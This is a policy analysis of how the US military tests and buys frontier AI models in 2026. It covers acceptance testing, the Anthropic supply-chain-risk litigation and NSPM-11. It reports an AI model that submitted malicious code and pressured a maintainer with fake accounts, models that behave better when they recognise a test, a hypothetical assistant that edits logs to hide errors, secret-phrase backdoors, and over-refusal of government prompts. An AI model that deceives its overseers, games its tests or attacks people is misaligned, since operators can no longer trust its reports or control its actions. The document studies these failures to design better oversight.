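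- The assistant behaves in real use as it does in the trials it fails to recognize.
- The unrecognized trials resemble real work. If the assistant overlooks only the dull ones, in which it has no reason to hide anything, even the 300 are worth less than they seem.
- Graders notice every failure.
- Testers know the share of recognized trials. In practice they have to estimate it, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

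Recent evidence suggests the problem is real but doesn't provide a figure to replace the 90%. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario with other models for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better alignment, better recognition of tests or both, and attack counts alone can't show which.

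The same investigation also shows that models don't always behave well in tests. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, so it apparently didn't attack just because it thought nobody would get hurt. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. It might therefore have passed a questionnaire about ethics, even though it failed when it had a task to complete. Acceptance tests need to give agents real tools and something to gain from misusing them, in a properly isolated environment.

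### What acceptance tests can find and what requires more access

Acceptance tests work best on failures that happen fairly often and leave evidence outside the model's control. Testers can create a double booking, let a planning assistant deal with it and compare its log with their own record. They can hide an enemy's instructions in a document to see whether the assistant follows them, or order it to stop halfway through a task. Testers don't need to know how the developer trained the model to do any of this, and the contract could set a pass mark for each test.

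Other failures are much harder to find from outside. Someone who tampered with the training data might have taught the model to misbehave only when it reads a certain phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases, so testers would be very unlikely to find the trigger phrase by trying phrases at random. The table shows which evidence would be most useful for each failure.

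| Possible failure | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Editing a log to hide a mistake | Acceptance test with an independent record |
| Obeying instructions planted by an enemy | Acceptance test with planted documents |
| Continuing after an order to stop | Acceptance test with real tools |
| Misbehaving only after a secret phrase | Training data and the model's internals |
| Behaving well only in recognized tests | Reasoning records, internals and samples of real use |
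| Passing because the developer trained on the test | Hidden test data and training records |

Testers with access to the training data could search it for suspicious material or copies of their own test questions. Access to the model's parameters would let them look for internal activity associated with recognizing a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Neither method is conclusive, because a search can miss a pattern nobody thought to look for, and suppressing one internal signal may change others.

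Experts with unusual access to a developer's evidence can still be unsure whether its models are aligned. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A military buyer who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

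The Pentagon could ask frontier developers for the same access it already seeks for simpler AI systems under its manual. A developer that refused to hand over its model's parameters might still let government testers, or an outside group such as METR, examine the model on the developer's computers. The Pentagon would have to negotiate for that right in the contract.

Real use could provide evidence that no staged test can. If auditors picked 30,000 real tasks at random and found that the model had been honest in all of them, they would have good evidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks of that kind, even if they didn't know how well it recognizes tests. They would have to check its logs against records it couldn't edit, such as those of the cargo loaded onto each aircraft. But auditors could gather this evidence only after people had begun to rely on the model. That may be acceptable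 for supply flights if someone can correct the mistakes, but with a weapon, a single failure could kill people before the auditors had finished.

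## The 2026 dispute over usage limits and the court rulings on Anthropic

When tests can't show that a model is safe for a particular use, its developer can forbid that use in the contract. Anthropic did this for two military uses of its model Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop accepting such limits. In March, after Anthropic refused to drop them, he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal court in California ruled one designation unlawful in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, partly because a developer can change how its model behaves.

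### The January memorandum

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (9 January 2026) is mainly a plan for adopting AI faster. Several of its orders also change what a developer must offer to win a sale, which makes them procurement levers, just as a required safety test would be. Each order rewards something different.

| Order | What it rewards in a developer |
|---|---|
| Deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release | Fast delivery and little need for military checks |
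| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days | Answers that the benchmarks count as truthful and free of ideology |
| Put "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services within 180 days | Willingness to give up limits on use |
| Let a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements | Reaching users before all the usual tests are complete |
| Decide future funding mainly by usage and effect on missions | Popularity with users and visible results |

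Hegseth made the first two "primary" purchasing criteria. Neither measures reliability, and only objectivity is close to alignment, because he tied it to "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". A good test of truthfulness might overlap with a test of honesty, but the planning assistant that edited its log could answer every factual question correctly and still hide its mistakes. Hegseth also described objectivity as the absence of ideological "tuning", and a benchmark based on that might measure little more than political slant. The benchmarks were due by 9 April, and it is unclear whether the CDAO published them. Developers would need to see at least the method to know whether safety training could lower their scores.

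The funding rule could also discourage candor, because an assistant that admits its errors may be less popular than one that reports every job as complete.

Hegseth's remark that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment", whatever he meant by that phrase, comes just before an order to measure how quickly the main AI projects deploy. An official who follows the memorandum therefore gets credit for deploying quickly but not for a delay that uncovers a fault. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", which could mean faster tests or fewer of them.

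Under the usual rule for commercial software, a developer's usage policy can bind the government through the seller's license. The "any lawful use" clause reverses that rule, and Hegseth wanted the clause in every contract for AI services by 8 July. A developer that accepts the clause with no further terms relies partly on limits that its customer can rewrite, because Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy and not a statute.

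Hegseth also told program managers to require modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This makes it easier to drop either a model that fails a safety test or a developer that refuses a contract term.

### The two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Most of the public facts about the dispute come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than Anthropic gave other customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see how the military used the model, so it depended on the Pentagon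 to respect the contract.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave". The reliability argument is partly about mission assurance, since a commander also loses if a weapon hits the wrong target. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because it believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated,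 which is an argument about what the law should be. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be an alignment failure.

The general point about reliability is plausible, since a developer usually knows its model's failures better than a customer does. But the court's account contains no error rates, and a limit that suits one model may be out of date for the next. A clause lifting the limit once a model passed agreed tests would have dealt with this, though both sides would have had to trust the tests.

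The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders, not suppliers, set the limits on military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He worried that a commander facing incoming missiles couldn't wait for that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a similar case for the Pentagon, stressing the uncertainty when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

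This objection is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against one that states two limits in advance and lets the buyer go elsewhere. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

Claude's built-in safeguards had caused at least one problem for a government user. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the court saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Still, buyers have good reason to check whether a general safety measure obstructs specialist work.

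### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security and using the Act implies that it is essential.

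Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this ban on commercial activity.

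Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, drawing on a four-page memorandum by Michael. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that its models might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

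The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a hostile supplier. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of the two statutes, from September 2025, so companies had little experience to guide them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit, and its revenue grew quickly after a judge blocked the measures in late March. But the threat was clearly much larger than losing a $200 million award. Although the Pentagon is a small customer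 for a frontier developer, it can also restrict what its contractors use, including companies that build Claude into their own products.

### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The table compares the contract language OpenAI published with the terms Anthropic wanted to keep.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
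|---|---|---|
| Limit on autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon must follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood at signing |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't access after deployment | Only in the cloud |
| Technical barrier to use in weapons | None that Anthropic could enforce | No model on board a weapon |
| Response to a breach | Could rely only on the contract | Could terminate the contract |

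OpenAI gave up more in principle, because its contract would allow autonomous weapons that the 2023 policy allows. But it kept a technical safeguard that Anthropic lacked. Its model runs only in the cloud, so it can't run on board a weapon, though it could still select targets from a data center.

In an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just won the work his company lost, and outsiders can't test the safety layer to see whether he was right.

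Less is known about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Both companies' models are on the Pentagon's enterprise portal, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. The two companies' newer contracts presumably include the "any lawful use" clause if officials followed the January memorandum.

OpenAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon would tolerate some technical safeguards if the developer let the law and Pentagon policy define the permitted uses. The dispute with Anthropic was therefore largely about who decides which uses are permitted. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so other terms may have mattered too.

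### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but found that the measures went far beyond that.

Lin relied mainly on the First Amendment, which prohibits the government from retaliating against protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin found direct evidence of a retaliatory motive in Michael's memorandum, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the same limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

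The government weakened its own case by arguing in one filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by signing.

Lin also held that the statute, section 3252, did not apply to Anthropic. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Hegseth had also declared that no less intrusive measure would work, without discussing any. Lin further held that the Pentagon had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first.

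Advance notice might have cleared up a technical misunderstanding. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. To change Claude's behavior, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving. The government did not rebut this, and its lawyers stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

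The government's fallback argument was that a future version might contain flaws that are hard to detect. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. That conclusion was reasonable given the record, but it probably overestimates the tests, which would be unlikely to reveal a behavior triggered only by a secret phrase.

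The ruling did not end the exclusion because the second designation was still in force. On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the second designation was made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review such designations. In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference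 in how the military obtains AI during a war.

By the May hearing, the judges were more interested in the opacity of AI models than in a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "The model is unpredictable," and notes that this is true of AI models generally. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might add new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

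The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Much of the difference from the California ruling comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
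| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Key conduct | Sabotage or other subversion | Includes "manipulate" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Excused by urgency |
| Designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

The majority held that a supply-chain risk exists if someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but finding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Although Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, the majority reasoned that the company still influences each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth did not have to choose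 milder measures and could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires intentional subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

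The courts also drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same facts. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon still gave it an award in 2025. Hegseth acted only after the company finally refused the contract term. But Amodei made that refusal in a public statement, so the timing can't show whether Hegseth was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity. Michael's memorandum suggests both mattered, since he cited the contract terms first and then Anthropic's conduct in the press.

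The courts disagreed partly because they had different things to decide. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which are hard to explain as a response to one contract term. Once Anthropic had shown a retaliatory motive, she required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain and required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused that exclusion. Henderson did not decide that question because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion.

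### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

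The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing plausible. The California ruling may not be final either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

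### Developer influence as a security risk

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, it could apply to every frontier developer, because they all shape their models through training and release new versions. Training a model to refuse a request arguably "denies" a function, whether the request is for help with an unlawful killing or a lawful one. The definition therefore doesn't explain why Hegseth excluded Anthropic but kept OpenAI and Google, whereas the refused contract term does. In practice, the ruling gives the Secretary wide discretion over which developers to treat as risks, so developers have a reason to avoid offending him.

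The table applies the majority's reasoning to some common safeguards. The court did not rule on each of them, so the middle column is an inference.

| Safeguard | Why it might count as a risk | Version with less developer control |
|---|---|---|
| Written limit on use | The developer may try to enforce it through the model | Limit tied to Pentagon policy, as in OpenAI's contract |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | The developer decides which functions to deny | List of trained refusals that the Pentagon can test |
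| Filter that blocks requests during use | The developer could block a lawful operation | Filter that the Pentagon operates |
| Replacing a faulty model | The new version may behave differently in other ways | Pentagon approval of each version |

Anthropic had already moved partway toward the last column. Claude Gov, the military version of its model, had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. This arrangement protected the military's secrets and its freedom to act, but it also meant Anthropic would not learn of misuse or a dangerous failure unless someone told it.

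The security concern is real, because a buyer that can't inspect a model's training has to trust the developer not to have hidden anything in the model, and a developer with strong views about a war might be tempted to. Being unable to inspect training also makes it hard to detect misalignment that the developer never intended. Excluding one company doesn't address either problem in the models that replace that company's.

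Removing the developer's influence would also conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires rapid reprogramming. If a weapon contained a language model, the Pentagon would probably depend on the developer to do the reprogramming. Hegseth's 30-day rule increases this dependence because each new release gives the developer another chance to change the model and leaves testers little time to find out what changed.

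The ruling could lead some developers to strip safeguards from the military versions of their models to avoid a dispute. Others might accept "any lawful use" without disclosing that their models are still trained to refuse some requests. That would be worse for the Pentagon than Anthropic's open refusal, because a commander could discover the limit during an operation. The majority's reading does little to discourage this concealment, because it treats disclosed and secret limits alike.

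A disclosure requirement would better address the majority's concern. The Pentagon could require every developer to list the behaviors it has trained its model to refuse, report changes with each new version, and let testers check the list against training records. Commanders would know what a model won't do before they rely on it. Testers would also get some of the evidence they need to look for misalignment.

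## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and what followed it

Three months after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump issued rules on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders these agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, but it also lists properties those models must have and limits what a developer can do to a model after delivery. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but in early December there was still no public sign of the update.

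### The four required properties

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the standard precise but adds that it is only as good as the means to verify it. The table gives the definition of each property and what a test of it would have to measure.

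| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | How often the system fails at specified tasks in specified conditions |
| Robustness | The ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones | How far performance falls as conditions get worse |
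| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it is given | Whether the system follows its assigned objectives, including when they change or conflict |
| Controllability | Being able to watch how a system runs and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed" | How often and how fast people notice a fault, stop it and correct it |

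Reliability is the easiest to test, provided that the contract for the planning assistant counts a doctored log as a failure.

To test robustness, testers would need to make the conditions worse. Suppose the assistant schedules flights correctly 98% of the time on a normal day and 90% of the time when half its messages arrive late. Testers can easily measure that drop, but NSPM-11 sets no limit on its size. They should also examine the extra errors, because an assistant that stops and asks for help is much safer than one that guesses. Robustness can also be undesirable, as when a model hides mistakes just as often in every condition.

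Steerability comes closest to alignment. Testers could order the assistant to put the deadline first in one run and full disclosure first in another, then count how often it complies. The phrase "internal behavior" in the definition suggests that the drafters meant more than outward conduct. Testing that would require access to the model's parameters, since a model that has adopted its assigned objective and one that only acts that way under observation can produce the same outputs. The definition also leaves open whose objectives count. Nguyen takes them to be the commander's, which is the natural reading, but under it a perfectly steerable model would also follow an unlawful order.

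Testing controllability means testing the operators as well as the software. Testers could plant faults, record how many the operators notice, and check whether an order to stop works. If operators notice 90% of faults and the order works 95% of the time, they stop about 86% of the faults. Operators notice fewer faults when an assistant edits its log, so the test needs a record that the assistant can't change.

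The memorandum's main testing requirement is meant to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list includes only one of the four properties, reliability. For the other three, an agency could read "designed to be" literally and accept a developer's account of the design as enough.

### Limits on changing a delivered model

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen summarizes this as no "kill switches". The reasoning is sound, because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work the same way tomorrow. Without this requirement, a hacker who broke into the developer's systems might also be able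 to send the military a sabotaged update.

The word "capability" sets a strict standard, because promising in a contract not to shut down a model doesn't remove the ability to do so. A developer can shut down a model that runs on servers it controls, whatever it has signed, but it can't shut down a copy that the military runs itself, as the military did with Claude. This could be a problem for OpenAI, whose main technical safeguard against use in weapons is that its models run only in the cloud, although much depends on who controls that cloud. Agencies may still decide that a promise is enough, since the memorandum lets them use "contractual clauses or other means".

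"Materially" has no definition. Retraining a model surely counts, but a new filter or a change to the standing instructions a model receives before each task can alter its behavior just as much. The contract would have to specify whether those changes count too.

### Repairing a model that hides its errors

Suppose the planning assistant handles 2,000 tasks a day across several air bases. Each day, 100 of those tasks (5%) involve a mistake the assistant could hide, and it hides two of those mistakes (2%). Two months after delivery, the developer's researchers discover in their own tests that the model hides mistakes, and they want to retrain it.

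The modification clause doesn't require the developer to report faults it finds. The developer needs approval only to change the delivered model, so a company that wants to avoid awkward questions could leave that version as it is and quietly fix the problem in the next one. The contract needs a separate duty to report faults, because otherwise the clause gives the developer a small incentive not to disclose them.

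A candid developer can retrain a copy of its model on its own computers without permission, because nobody in the military depends on that copy yet. Before the developer can replace the old version with the new one, the agency has to know what is changing and agree to it. NSPM-11 doesn't name an official who decides, set a time limit or provide an emergency route.

While the new version awaits approval, the old one keeps hiding two errors a day. A 10-day approval would mean 20 more hidden errors, and a 30-day wait, Hegseth's target for fielding new models, would mean 60. A full security authorization, which routinely takes three to six months, would mean between 180 and 360. Only the agency, not the developer, can shut the old version down during the wait. The agency could also take the assistant off the most sensitive flights or have a clerk check each night's log against the cargo records.

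The delay protects users if the agency spends it on testing, because retraining can fix one behavior and disturb another. The new version might almost never hide a mistake but be so cautious that it stops to ask for help in 1% of tasks. That would be 20 interruptions a day, and if they came at night with nobody at the desk, aircraft could leave without their cargo. Worse, the retraining might have taught the assistant to hide errors only where the developer's graders don't look, in which case the developer's own tests would show a successful repair.

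A short trial could provide most of the protection and avoid most of the delay. The agency could run the new version alongside the old one for a week without letting the new version book anything. The new version would handle about 14,000 tasks, about 700 of which would give it a chance to hide a mistake. The old version would hide about 14 on average. If auditors compared the new version's reports with independent records and found nothing hidden, they could rule out a rate above roughly 0.4% (3/700) with 95% confidence. This would be good evidence that the repair worked, if the assistant behaves the same way when it makes real bookings. It would not show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

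A contract could settle all of this beforehand by including a deadline for reporting faults, an agreed test for repairs, a deadline for the agency's response and a way to restore the old version. NSPM-11 requires none of these terms. It defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and remedying malfunctions, but doesn't use the term anywhere else in its published text.

### The order on reviewing models before release

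On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of frontier models. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the NSA determines when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then submit it for independent review before public release, which leaves time to repair any flaws.

The order would probably not have caught the planning assistant. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the framework as one for assessing models' cyber capabilities, and a reviewer testing whether a model can break into computers may have no reason to check whether it edits its own logs. Developers can also decline to take part. But if the NSA has examined a model before release, military testers can build on that work, which helps when they have only 30 days.

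### Ending contracts for a "pattern of conduct"

NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as directed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Given the timing, the White House very likely intended this.

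The text is narrower than that because it never requires companies to accept "any lawful use", and a written limit on use doesn't by itself disable or modify anything. It is also broader, because the policies include the four properties and the testing requirement. A developer that kept delivering models it knew to be unreliable would arguably show a pattern of conduct too, so an official could cite the memorandum to drop a supplier over safety. That case would be harder to make, because a refusal to sign is easy to document, while showing that a model isn't steerable takes a test that the government had not yet written.

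Companies have little protection against a mistaken finding. The memorandum doesn't define a pattern or provide for a hearing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company would have to rely on its contract or, like Anthropic, on the Constitution and other laws.

Agency heads can waive a company's exclusion for up to a year if they need the relationship for national security. A waiver does not excuse any fault in the company's model. Possible grounds include urgent operations, sharing intelligence about threats, and test and evaluation. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The testing exception is sensible because the NSA would need to test the excluded company's models, as well as others, to learn whether hiding errors is a problem with one company's models or with frontier models in general.

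Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, raises a more basic objection in his half of the article with Nguyen. He asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The waivers only partly address this objection, because they are temporary and a company under threat of exclusion may not put its best people on the work.

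### Research priorities and standard tests

Agencies must also prioritize research on technologies that enable the four properties. This is the memorandum's most direct support for alignment work, much of which is about steering and correcting models. But the research must serve "mission requirements", which include constitutional protections, and the order has no budget. A study of why models hide mistakes would probably qualify if someone tied it to a job such as supply planning, but research with no military use in view might not. The White House also wanted plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if there is money for one.

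The memorandum gave the Pentagon (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation to the White House. Common methods would improve on a system in which one service can ignore another's results, and would give developers a better idea of what they have to pass.

Given the choice of the NSA, these tests will probably concentrate on security. A related order for a joint strategy on risk management and assurance calls for baseline AI security practices, and NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. An assistant could meet all three criteria, by keeping its data secret, running untampered software and staying online, and still mislead its operator.

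Nguyen points out that the Biden administration had sent frontier models to the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Government testers can use classified scenarios and hide their questions from developers, which makes cheating harder. But they submit their methods for review before publication "where appropriate", so some may never be released. If a method stays secret, other customers can't ask for the test and outside researchers can't find its mistakes.

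### The rules that NSPM-11 replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and its associated guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum has nothing comparable to the earlier framework, which prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also objects that the text promises to protect the privacy of "American citizens", when noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes more neutrally that NSPM-11 keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirements for several layers of review before deployment.

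EPIC's objection was partly premature. It came four days after the signing, and the memorandum orders a new governance policy within 90 days that is as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. The objection becomes much stronger if the new policy is late or vague, because the old guidance ended immediately.

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the adoption of AI and left agencies dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises troops the most advanced, secure and reliable systems, along with responsible use. Nguyen largely accepts this and thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Klare sees a shift toward caution after the deregulation of 2025 and attributes the shift partly to models that had got around their guardrails. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He likes the emphasis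 on commanders' responsibility but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

Horowitz's doubt seems the most important of these, because almost everything in NSPM-11 that is relevant to safety depends on documents that other officials still had to write.

### What the deadlines produced

The updated Directive 3000.09, the governance policy, a classified annex and a plan for computing facilities that was to include the test range were due by the 90-day deadline of 3 September. The test methods and the risk management strategy were due by the 120-day deadline of 3 October. It is unclear whether officials finished any of these on time. Some of the work could be complete without the public knowing, because the annex is classified and the test methods went to the White House first.

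The directive's absence is the most noticeable, because the Pentagon published both earlier versions. Outsiders have only the 2023 version to go by, and they can't tell whether the rewrite will keep the senior reviews, loosen the test requirements or change the definitions. Before the deadline, Crowell & Moring thought the rewrite might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Horowitz expected an update anyway and hoped it would at least be easier for the public to understand. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what was going into the rewrite, and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS.

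NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year, whereas the Pentagon's own rule required one every ten years. Annual review suits a technology that changes this fast, but it means that a developer can't assume a test requirement will last longer than a year.

The Pentagon was still able to publish other AI policy at the time. The instruction on AI-generated code that Harper reported took effect on 8 September, five days after the deadline, though NSPM-11 had not specifically ordered it. On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Its staff will need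 to know which of their weapons require senior review, and for now the public policy on that is still the one from 2023.

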